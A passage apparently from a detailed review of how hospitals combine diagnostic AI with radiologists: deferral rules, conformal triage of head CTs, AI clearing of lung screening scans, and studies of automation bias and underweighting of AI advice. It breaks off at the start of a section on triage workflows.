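Chow's rule considers only where the AI is unsure. If the clinician is even more likely to be wrong on the same scan, referring it makes matters worse. Learning to defer takes this into account by training a separate model, the router, on past cases that record what both the AI and the clinician answered. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, state the ideal rule, which is to send each case x to the reader j with the lowest

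expected error cost of j on x + fee for consulting j

Whether to refer a scan depends on the clinician's chance of error as well as the AI's. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of error on a certain kind of scan and the clinician has a 10% chance. Referral then lowers the chance of error by 10 percentage points, so it is right if the clinician's fee is less than a tenth of the cost of an error. If the clinician's chance of error is 25%, the AI should keep the scan, even though most rules based on the AI's confidence would refer it.

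Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, and much of it uses simulated clinicians. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) simulated an expert whose accuracy depended on whether the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulated a radiologist whose accuracy changed over the working week. An ordinary router sent this radiologist nearly the same share of cases throughout, while one that tracked the changes sent fewer as the radiologist tired. A real router would need frequent data on each reader's accuracy, which few hospitals collect.

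Results with real radiologists' readings are mixed. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. They pooled the radiologists into one average reader because no single one had read enough images. The AI alone was right in 92.0% of judgments and the unaided reader in 91.9%. A router that chose between the two did no better than the AI alone, at 92.0%. When the router could also send a case to the radiologist together with the AI's opinion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a human.

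That is a large gain, but a router given only the name of the finding, without the image, did equally well. It must have learned which reader was best for each of the 14 findings rather than which scans were hard. A hospital could list the best reader for each finding without training a router. The gain also needs to be confirmed on more data, because the study's two larger datasets had only simulated AI-assisted readings.

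The best-known system of this kind is Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow (CoDoC). *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested it on mammograms and on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, but not on CT. CoDoC needs only a score from the diagnostic AI, not access to its inner workings. To learn when to defer, it uses past cases with the AI's score, the true answer and the clinician's opinion. For every score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more often right on diseased patients and on healthy ones, and weights the two groups by how much the hospital values sensitivity over specificity. It defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician does better on this weighted comparison. When the past cases include few cancers, a threshold may look best only by chance, so CoDoC smooths its estimates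 across neighboring scores.

On past mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC with deferral to the usual two readers produced 25% fewer false positives than the two readers alone, at the same detection rate, and cut reading work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with three of five commercial products. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have helped much with the other two.

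CoDoC would face two obstacles on CT. First, many bleed detectors give only a yes or no, and CoDoC needs a more detailed score to decide which scans a clinician should check. Second, it needs many diseased cases that come with an independent clinical opinion. The British version was trained on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and its developers used nearly 49,000 more cases to choose among versions.

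### Conformal triage for head CT, step by step

A hospital may prefer a method that promises a limit on errors without modeling its clinicians. Conformal triage, which a team tested in 2024 on head CTs from Massachusetts General Hospital, does this for any AI that gives a score. The AI in the test looked for bleeds and other major abnormalities, such as tumors. The method works as follows:

1. **Collect local calibration scans.** These are recent scans from the same hospital with known answers. The team drew 3,000 from a series of 9,122 consecutive head CTs. A text program had taken the answers from radiology reports, and a neuroradiologist had verified them.
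2. **Score them.** The unmodified AI gives each slice a probability, and a simple function combines these into one score per scan.
3. **Set the upper threshold.** Starting from the highest scores, the method lowers the threshold step by step. At each step it counts the healthy scans above the threshold and computes a binomial upper bound, the highest true share of healthy scans that is still compatible with that count. It stops before the bound passes the limit, which is 10% if the hospital wants a PPV of 90%.
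4. **Set the lower threshold.** The method does the same from the bottom with diseased scans. For an NPV of 95%, the limit is 5%.
5. **Sort new scans.** Those above the upper threshold form the high-risk group and those below the lower one the low-risk group. On the scans in between, the AI abstains and a clinician decides.

The binomial bound accounts for chance in a small sample. If 5 of 100 calibration scans above a threshold are healthy, the observed share is 5%, but the true share could be as high as 10.2% (with 95% confidence), so the threshold fails if the limit is 10%. If 50 of 1,000 are healthy, the observed share is the same, but the bound is 6.3%, so the threshold passes.

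With targets of 90% for PPV and 95% for NPV, the AI abstained on 14% of scans. False positives fell from 233 with a single threshold to 8, and their share of all alerts fell from 45% to 5%. These figures imply that total alerts fell from about 520 to 160, and correct alerts from about 285 to 150. Most of the roughly 135 scans that lost a correct alert presumably moved to the uncertain group, where a radiologist has to find the abnormality without an alert.

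The promise holds only if the calibration scans represent future patients. The team also applied the thresholds to 827 other head CTs from the same hospital, which a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labeled. The PPV stayed above its target, but the NPV fell below its own. The calibration scans included a larger share of negatives, partly because their labels came from routine reports, which miss some abnormalities that a careful second reading finds. A rule that a neuroradiologist set by hand was no more stable, with a PPV of 92% on the carefully labeled scans and 70% on the larger set.

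Even when the guarantee holds, an NPV of 95% is far too low for clearing scans, because it allows p to be as high as 5%. Under the illustrative costs, checking a scan with that p costs 5 units and prevents 90 units of harm. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.28%, a hospital would need about 1,080 low-risk calibration scans with no misses, or about 1,700 with one miss. The low-risk label can still help a department decide which scans to read last.

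Other conformal methods give different guarantees. Ordinary conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, such as "bleed", "no bleed" or both, and guarantees that the set contains the truth in, say, 95% of cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that this guarantee does not apply separately to cases where the set holds a single answer, so the AI may be wrong in more than 5% of them. The guarantee can also hold overall but fail entirely for a rare disease. If 5% of head CTs show a bleed, a program that always answers "no bleed" is right 95% of the time but misses every bleed. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, coverage of the rare class was below 1% on some datasets. Setting a separate limit for each class raised that coverage by 62 percentage points on average.

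### Newer work on lung nodules

Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, used a related method to limit the share of nodules that a CT detector misses. It lowers the detector's threshold, and so shows the radiologist more candidates, until

(n × average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

Here n is the number of calibration scans. With 100 scans and a limit of 10%, the detector may miss an average of at most 9.1% of nodules per scan during calibration. For nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, the detector reached a sensitivity of 91.35% with 2.25 false positives per scan. It could not efficiently find nodules that only one radiologist had marked, so the guarantee depends on which findings the experts agree are nodules. The guarantee also applies only to the average over many scans and does not identify which scan contains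 a missed nodule.

*Adaptive geometric-attention network for two-stage lung nodule segmentation and malignancy classification* simulated a three-way split of nodules on CT. The AI accepted 38.8% as benign without review, sent 41.7% to a radiologist and gave the rest priority. The paper reports a missed malignancy rate of 0.3% in the accepted group, which would be close to the cost rule's threshold. But it also reports an accuracy of 96.7% for that group. Since the AI labelled every nodule in the group benign, that accuracy implies that 3.3% were malignant. A hospital would have to know which figure is right, because at 3.3% a radiologist should review all the accepted nodules.

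### Clearing normal scans in lung screening

Screening is the most promising place to let AI clear scans, since most participants are healthy and all have the same kind of scan. Three studies compared AI readings with expert readings and with cancers that doctors later confirmed.

Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues screened 990 women who had smoked heavily (*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, 2026). Dos Santos, Teles and colleagues ran software on 779 earlier screening scans (*Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, 2025). Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues did the same with scans from a British trial (*Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, 2025).

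| | Stockholm | Brazil | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible cut in reading | 49% | 65% | 79% |
| AI-negative scans that experts called positive | about 5% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Confirmed cancers that the AI called negative | 0 of 15 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 31 |

Whether the AI may clear these scans depends on what counts as the disease. In the British study, p is 8.0% if the disease is a nodule that experts would follow up, and 0.2% if it is proven cancer. Most nodules are harmless, so missing one is far less serious than missing a cancer, and the cancer figure is the right one to combine with an M of 2,000. At 0.2%, the AI could clear the scan under the rule. But the confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 1.0%, and at 1.0% every scan would need a reader. In the one cancer case the AI called negative, it had detected the nodule, but the nodule was below the program's size limit of 100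 mm³.

In Stockholm, the AI correctly called 489 scans negative. It missed or underrated 29 of the 207 scans with a nodule of at least 6 mm, a false negative rate of 14%. None of the cancers that doctors treated during the study was in these 29 scans, and all 29 would have counted as negative under newer European criteria based on volume. This is encouraging, but three features of the study probably make the AI look more accurate than it is. Both radiologists could see its report as they read, so they may have overlooked some of the same nodules. The software looks only for solid nodules and the solid parts of mixed ones. When the study ended, 14 women with positive scans still had no diagnosis, mainly because their lesions were small and hazy. The software can't detect purely hazy lesions, so any cancers among those women could be ones it missed.

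The Brazilian program's software classified 507 scans as negative, but experts considered 11 of them positive. Ten of the 11 were in category 3 (probably benign) of Lung-RADS, a scale of suspicion from 1 to 4. According to the paper's text, the software missed no category 4 scans, but the paper's table lists one, in the highly suspicious group 4B. That lesion was unchanged a year later. The nodules the software failed to mark measured up to 44 mm, and 62% of them were not fully solid.

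Even with zero missed cancers in about 500 scans, the true rate of missed cancers could still be as high as 0.6%, twice the threshold. Pooling the Stockholm and Brazil results would lower that limit to about 0.3%, but they came from different software. Radiologists miss nodules too. In a European screening trial, *Feasibility of AI as first reader* (2025) found that AI wrongly classified significantly fewer scans as negative than radiologists did.

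The larger obstacle is that a scan cleared by the AI may still show other abnormalities. The Stockholm radiologists also reported severe emphysema, calcified heart arteries, enlarged lymph nodes and tumors outside the lungs. The 49% saving assumes that nobody looks for these on the cleared scans. A program would have to accept missing them, add software that detects them, or have someone read the scans anyway. Dos Santos and colleagues more cautiously suggest putting AI-negative scans at the end of the reading list. That saves no reading time but gets suspicious scans read sooner.

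### Reasons to check whatever the score

Every rule so far relies on a value of p from similar scans. A hospital should send a scan to a clinician, regardless of the AI's result, when there are too few similar scans or the score leaves out something important.

Recent surgery is one reason to ask a clinician to check a scan. Blood, air, metal and scar tissue in the surgical field differ from the anatomy in most training scans. In Basel, changes from surgery or an earlier stroke were the most common identifiable cause of Aidoc's false alarms. Several validation studies left such patients out, so the PPV and NPV from those studies don't apply to them.

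Poor image quality is another reason to ask for a check. The aneurysm software that Goelz and colleagues tested accepted nine very noisy sets of images and reported no aneurysm on any of them. A low score on a blurred or noisy scan may mean only that the software couldn't detect the lesion, so a technologist's note about movement or weak contrast should be enough to trigger a check.

An unfamiliar protocol calls for the same caution. In the Tianjin study, a sharper kernel more than halved the nodule program's sensitivity. Until a hospital has tested a new scanner, kernel or dose, it has no measured p for scans that use it. Staff can lift this trigger for each protocol once they have enough local results.

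The fourth trigger is a conflict between the software's result and the patient's symptoms. The software analyzes only the images, but a sudden, severe headache makes a bleed much more likely even before the scan. For an average emergency patient with a 10% chance of a bleed, a negative result from the detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity leaves p at 1.2%. If the symptoms suggest a 40% chance, the same result leaves p at 6.6%. A clinician should also check an alert before treatment if the patient's symptoms don't fit, because a low prior chance lowers the PPV.

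These triggers have to override the score rather than adjust it. *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours* (Moon and Jiang, 2026) examines a system that passes low-risk outlines for radiotherapy planning and sends the rest to a human. The system had passed some outlines that were empty or lacked a measurement needed to judge the risk. A fixed rule sent all of these to review without changing the scores, the threshold or the decisions on complete outlines. A hospital can build similar rules from data it already has, such as surgery dates in the patient's record and the kernel and slice thickness in the image header. Rules based on symptoms are harder to automate because referral forms are often brief, so the examining doctor needs a simple way to request a check.

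## How radiologists respond when the AI is right and when it is wrong

A human check works only if the clinician rejects wrong AI outputs and accepts correct ones. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, can make this check fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research from aviation and monitoring tasks in which people both missed problems that an automated system had not flagged and followed its incorrect advice. Clinicians can also give the AI too little weight and keep a wrong reading despite a correct alert.

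### Head CT with and without AI

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 30 readers from four British hospital groups. Ten were radiologists, 15 were emergency doctors and five were radiographers, who operate the scanners. Each read the same 150 head CTs without AI and then, after a two-week break, with Qure.ai's program qER. A panel of neuroradiologists judged that 98 of the scans showed a critical finding, such as a bleed, a skull fracture or signs of a stroke.

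With AI, the readers' sensitivity for critical findings rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. Their AUC did not change significantly. Novak and colleagues conclude that the readers became more willing to report a finding without getting better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones. The AI's marks probably made them look again at places they had passed over, but they could not dismiss enough of the false marks. For bleeds alone, their AUC rose from 0.853 to 0.956.

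If 10% of 1,000 emergency department scans showed a critical finding, the same changes would mean about 7 more findings caught and 50 more false positives. Using the illustrative costs from the cost rule (2,000 units for a miss and 200 for acting on a false positive), the AI would save about 14,000 units by reducing misses and add about 10,000 in false positives. At a prevalence of 5%, it would save about 7,000 and add almost 11,000.

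The results for each type of finding suggest that the AI's weaknesses carried over to the readers. qER found only 57.6% of bleeds in the brain tissue and 65.0% of those in the brain's fluid-filled chambers, and using it did not improve the readers' sensitivity for either type. Its specificity for signs of stroke was only 69.9%, and the readers' specificity for these signs fell when they used qER. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but proving that it did would require comparing readings on the individual scans that the AI got wrong.

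Because everyone read the scans without AI first, practice or memory may have contributed to the change. The test also left out patients with previous brain surgery, whose scans cause many of the false alarms in hospitals. Qure.ai supported the study and employs some of its authors.

Other CT evidence is more limited. In *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system*, five Japanese radiologic technologists read 100 head CTs with and without AI. AUC improved significantly in only 5 of 30 comparisons (five readers, six detection tasks each), but a study this small could easily miss modest gains.

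The *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study that compared how long radiologists took to read head CTs when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer when the AI had raised a false alarm and 1 minute 5 seconds longer when it had missed a bleed. They may have spent the extra time questioning the AI's result, but the scans that AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so these scans might have taken longer to read even without the AI.

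### Cancers that the AI missed on mammograms

The clearest experiments on wrong AI outputs used images other than CT. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening program assess 60 mammograms. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read the mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI program. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that Lunit missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged.

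On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (10 cancers) to 39% with it (5 or 6 cancers).

Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on these cases the readers' gaze settled on the image 0.44 times per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. The rate fell by about 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Less searching may partly explain why they found fewer cancers, but readers may also have looked at a suspicious area and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

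In the 14 cases where the AI raised false alarms, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with AI, even though the program had placed three marks. The marks had low scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

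Both results could also have occurred because the readers became less inclined to call any mammogram suspicious in the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The experiment cannot rule this out because all ten readers did the round without AI first.

The effect would also matter less in screening than the test set suggests, because the AI had missed 14 of the set's 40 cancers (35%). If an AI misses 10% of cancers, a 32-point drop in radiologists' sensitivity on those cases would mean about 3 more missed cancers per 100, which better detection of the other 90 could offset.

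In the earlier eye-tracking study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and had a higher average AUC with AI than without it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they spent more time on the areas the AI had marked and less on the rest of the breast. This shift in attention helps when the cancer lies inside a marked area but could do harm when it lies elsewhere.

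### False aneurysms on MR angiography

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a Munich study of how radiologists respond to false alarms on MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the program had marked a harmless structure, such as a loop in an artery, as an aneurysm. Each session mixed readings with and without AI, so practice is a less likely explanation for any difference between the two than in the tests where everyone read without AI first.

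The effect depended strongly on experience. Each group had three readers, who together gave 30 ratings of the falsely marked places:

| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

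The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for these places 21 times with AI and 9 times without it. But they also benefited most from correct marks. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the more experienced groups had little room to improve.

The study's setup encouraged readers to trust the AI. Before the test, the researchers showed them five examples in which the AI was right, and during the test, they told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Some readers may also have followed a false mark without believing it. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

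An earlier experiment suggests that even long experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

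These drops are larger than the harm done by wrong advice alone, because they are measured against readings with right suggestions and so include any help those suggestions gave. Measuring the harm separately would require the same radiologists' unaided ratings of the 12 mammograms.

### Do heat maps make wrong advice more persuasive?

A heat map shows which part of an image contributed most to the AI's output. It could expose a mistake by highlighting an irrelevant area, or make the mistake more convincing by giving the radiologist something to look at.

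AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first unaided, then with AI advice, and then with heat maps added. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale of suspicion. When the advice came first, radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of readings without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

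Heat maps therefore seemed to make wrong advice less persuasive, but they always came in the third round, when the radiologists had already seen each mammogram twice. The errors were also artificial. If the researchers altered only the recommended category, the heat map still came from a model that had classified the image correctly, so it could have contradicted the altered advice. When a real program mistakes a calcified fold for a bleed, its heat map will probably highlight the fold.

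RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions* tested doctors reading chest X-rays with both correct and incorrect AI advice. It compared local explanations, which highlight parts of the image, with global ones, which show similar past cases. When the AI was right, doctors were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations also led doctors to agree with the advice more often and consider it for less time. They did not protect doctors against wrong advice, but the difference was too small to conclude that they made it more persuasive.

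### From planted errors to real hospitals

In these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a radiologist should expect from a commercial product:

| Experiment | Images | Share with wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|
| British screening readers | Mammograms | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Munich | MR angiography | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Milan | Mammograms | 30% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms | 12 of the last 40 (30%) |

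Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but readers who see the AI fail often may trust it less than radiologists who see one error a week. If so, the experiments underestimate automation bias. They could also overestimate it, because no patient suffers from a wrong answer in a test and the readers may have taken less care than they would at work. The experiments show that wrong outputs can mislead skilled readers, but do not establish how often this happens in a hospital.

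Counting how often readers agree with a wrong AI also overstates the AI's influence, because the reader might have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows this with microscope slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In 93 of those 120, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had already been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. In 477 cases, pathologists who had been wrong without AI were right with it.

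Time pressure, common in emergency departments, could make wrong AI advice more harmful. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumor cells on tissue slides. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

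### When radiologists give the AI too little weight

The most detailed evidence that radiologists underweight AI predictions comes from chest X-rays. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each disease, sometimes with the AI's estimate on screen and sometimes without it. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

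The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average. With its help, their estimates moved closer to the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when the AI was uncertain, and these effects roughly canceled out.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the AI's output with their own opinion:

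log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common an output is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. A perfect reasoner would set both weights, b and d, to 1 and calculate the likelihood ratio for patients whose images look like the one on the screen. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of about 0.26 and their own reading a weight of about 0.88.

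The radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of what they had seen themselves. That is a mistake, because both assessments come from the same image. A shadow that makes a radiologist suspicious may also have raised the AI's score, and treating the two as independent would then count the same evidence twice.

### How double counting misleads

An invented example with 1,000 head CTs shows how this can mislead a radiologist. Suppose the AI scores each scan low, medium or high, and the radiologist sometimes notices a bright patch that could be blood or calcium.

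| Scans | With a bleed | Without a bleed | Chance of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| AI gives a medium score | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Radiologist sees a bright patch | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Both | 8 | 40 | 17% |

A radiologist who sees the patch should put the chance of a bleed at 40%. The AI then gives the scan a medium score. Across all scans, a medium score is three times as common with a bleed (20 of 100 scans) as without one (60 of 900). If the radiologist treats the score as evidence independent of the patch, the odds of a bleed triple from 2:3 to 2:1, and the chance rises to 67%.

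The correct answer is 17%, so the medium score should have lowered the radiologist's suspicion. In this example, blood that is bright enough to notice usually gets a high score, while calcium often gets a medium one. Among scans with a visible patch, a medium score therefore makes calcium more likely, even though it makes blood more likely when nothing else is known about the scan.

Giving the AI little weight makes this mistake smaller but does not remove it. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would end up at about 48%, above the original 40%.

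A radiologist can therefore underweight the AI and still follow it into an error. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so an alert is 18 times as likely when there is a bleed as when there isn't. If the radiologist gives the alert a weight of 0.26, it only doubles the odds of a bleed. That would still raise the radiologist's estimate of the probability of a bleed from 40% to about 60%, which may be enough to change the report.

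The estimated weights may not apply to CT products, because the X-ray program displayed probabilities, while many bleed detectors give only a yes or no, so a low-probability alert looks the same as a high-probability one. The effect of AI also varied widely between radiologists. Among those whom Agarwal and colleagues could compare with and without AI on the same patients, 48% improved on average when they used it.

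Radiologists also miss bleeds on CT that the AI has correctly flagged. The Moscow radiologists missed 12, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues show two of them, a small subdural bleed in a shrunken brain and a bleed outside the dura after a fall. This is underweighting only if the radiologists saw the alerts and dismissed them, and they may never have looked at them.

### Clots in the lungs: five years of routine use

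The lung clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also tracked how radiologists responded to the detector over time. It covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans, but only about 62,900 of those scans came after the AI was in place. When the detector found a clot, it showed an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious slice and a heat map.

In the first year, the radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. Throughout, they rarely disagreed with the AI's negative results.

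Individual radiologists differed widely from these averages. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost no alerts, while the most skeptical 5% rejected about half or more. The skeptics' rejection rate at first followed the general trend, falling from about 65% to 30% by year two, but later rose again. Women rejected 11.6% of alerts and men 18.0%. Years of experience made no clear difference, unlike in the Munich results.

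Some of this spread is due to chance, because many radiologists saw few alerts. A quarter of them received 31 or fewer over the whole period, or about six a year. A radiologist who rejects 12% of alerts in the long run has a 46% chance of rejecting none in a year with six alerts.

Agreement with the AI also varied with how often radiologists opened the preview. Those who opened it for about a quarter of alerts agreed most often, in 91% of cases. Agreement was 81% among both those who opened it for 8% of alerts and those who opened it for 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who seldom opened it relied on their own reading, while those who opened it most examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it. A hospital that saw only the agreement rates could not distinguish these two groups.

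### Learning or automation bias?

The fall in rejections could be good or bad news. Radiologists may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. The following invented figures for 1,000 alerts show that both can produce the same fall from 30% to 12%:

| Alerts rejected | First year | Year two, after learning | Year two, with automation bias |
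|---|---|---|---|
| Of 850 correct alerts | 170 | 10 | 80 |
| Of 150 wrong alerts | 130 | 110 | 40 |
| Total | 300 (30%) | 120 (12%) | 120 (12%) |

After learning, the radiologists miss far fewer real clots and still recognize most of the false alarms. With automation bias, they accept 110 false alarms instead of 20, and those patients may receive blood thinners they don't need.

The alerts themselves might also have become more accurate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the software's core function stayed the same while its interface improved. But if radiologists had begun to accept more of the same alerts, the share of scans they reported as positive should have risen by about 2 percentage points. No such rise is visible, although the monthly share varied between 7% and 14%, which could easily hide one.

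Follow-up scans give only weak evidence of whether rejected alerts were correct. Based on the percentages in the paper, 26 patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected an alert. On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist agreed that 8 patients had a clot and 17 did not. Some of the alerts rejected for those 8 patients may have been correct, but a clot could also have formed between the scans, and patients who return for another scan are more likely to be ill.

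To separate learning from automation bias, experts would have to reread the scans from a random sample of each year's alerts without knowing the year, the AI's result or the original report. The sample would also have to include alerts that radiologists accepted, because any false alarms that misled them would be in that group. Learning would lower the rejection rate only for correct alerts, while automation bias would also lower it sharply for wrong ones.

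The rereading would not show whether AI causes radiologists to miss clots that it hasn't flagged. To test this, a hospital could hide the AI's result on a random share of scans and have experts reread a sample from both groups. If radiologists who see the AI's negative result find fewer of the clots it missed than radiologists who don't, the AI is making them less attentive. Clots that the AI misses are rare, so the sample would have to be large.

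### Remedies aimed at the reader

In the Milan test, forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result did little to protect radiologists from wrong advice. Those who read first changed a correct opinion to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of readings, compared with 36.1% who followed it when it came first. With heat maps, the two figures were 17.2% and 17.8%. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, who led the Milan study, still recommends reading first. Recording the first opinion also shows when the AI changed a reading and whether the change was right. Whether a department has time for this extra step depends on its workflow.

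**Showing error rates.** Agarwal and colleagues told radiologists how accurate the AI was before the experiment, but they still gave the AI too little weight. An overall error rate also doesn't prevent double counting. To avoid that, a radiologist needs the error rate for similar findings, such as how often an alert is right when there is a bright line along the falx. A hospital could calculate this from its own past alerts, but nobody seems to have tested whether showing it to radiologists improves their readings. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that tested the effect of error rates on mock jurors, not on radiologists.

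In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to judge 90 chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. The AI result was wrong for 12 of them. When the AI wrongly reported no cancer, the radiologists missed 33.0% of cases, but only 20.7% if the display put a box around the region in question. When the AI wrongly reported cancer, they agreed with it in 86.0% of cases if they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result on file, and in 80.5% if they believed it would delete it. The second difference is small, but it is consistent with the Munich readers' legal worries. Both results need a larger test because there were only four false negatives and eight false positives.

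Practice with the AI can worsen automation bias if it includes only correct outputs. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, and a vendor's demonstration could have the same effect by accident. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 sample outputs, but this prevented neither underweighting nor double counting. Training on a product's typical mistakes seems more promising. For the three programs compared in Stockholm, this training would cover folds of the dura for one program and meningiomas for another. Pesapane also suggests that radiologists note every disagreement with the AI, which would gradually produce a list of typical mistakes for their own department. These ideas still need testing on readers.

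Taib and colleagues found that the AI's missed cancers misled readers but its false alarms did not. AuntMinnie reports that they want vendors to set thresholds that reduce misses. They also warn against adding more marks, because cases with four or more took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. However, lowering a given model's threshold to reduce misses nearly always adds marks.

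The advice also assumes that readers can dismiss the extra false alarms, which the head CT readers in AI-REACT and the residents in Munich often failed to do. For example, the Siemens update in Würzburg found 11 more bleeds but raised 22 more false alarms. Experienced neuroradiologists might reject nearly all of those false alarms. If residents reading alone at night accepted half of them, the update would lead to 11 more correct diagnoses and 11 more wrong ones.

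## Where the human check sits in the workflow and who answers for it

A hospital can also limit the harm from wrong AI outputs by choosing when radiologists see them. The main arrangements guard against different errors.

| Arrangement | Who sees what, and when | Guards against | Lets through | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | AI moves suspicious scans up the list, then a radiologist reads every scan | Late diagnosis | Disease the AI misses gets no head start | Time spent on false alarms |
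| AI during reading | The radiologist sees the AI's marks while reading | Overlooked findings | Shared misses, and false marks the reader accepts | Time to dismiss false marks |
| AI after a first reading | The radiologist records an opinion, then sees the AI's result and may revise it | Overlooked findings, and a first search steered by the AI | Shared misses, and correct marks the reader rejects | A second look at the scan |
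| AI as one of two readers | AI and a radiologist read separately, and another radiologist settles disagreements | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors that both make | An extra reading for each disagreement |
| AI clearing scans alone | Nobody reads the scans that the AI calls normal | No errors, only workload | Every AI miss, and diseases it doesn't look for | Saves a reading per cleared scan |

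### Triage before reading

With triage, a radiologist still reads every scan, so the main benefit should be speed. Savage and colleagues tested this on 9,954 head CTs at the University of Alabama at Birmingham in 2021 and published the results in 2024. Radiologists read 3,716 scans without AI and, in a later period, 6,238 with Aidoc's triage software.

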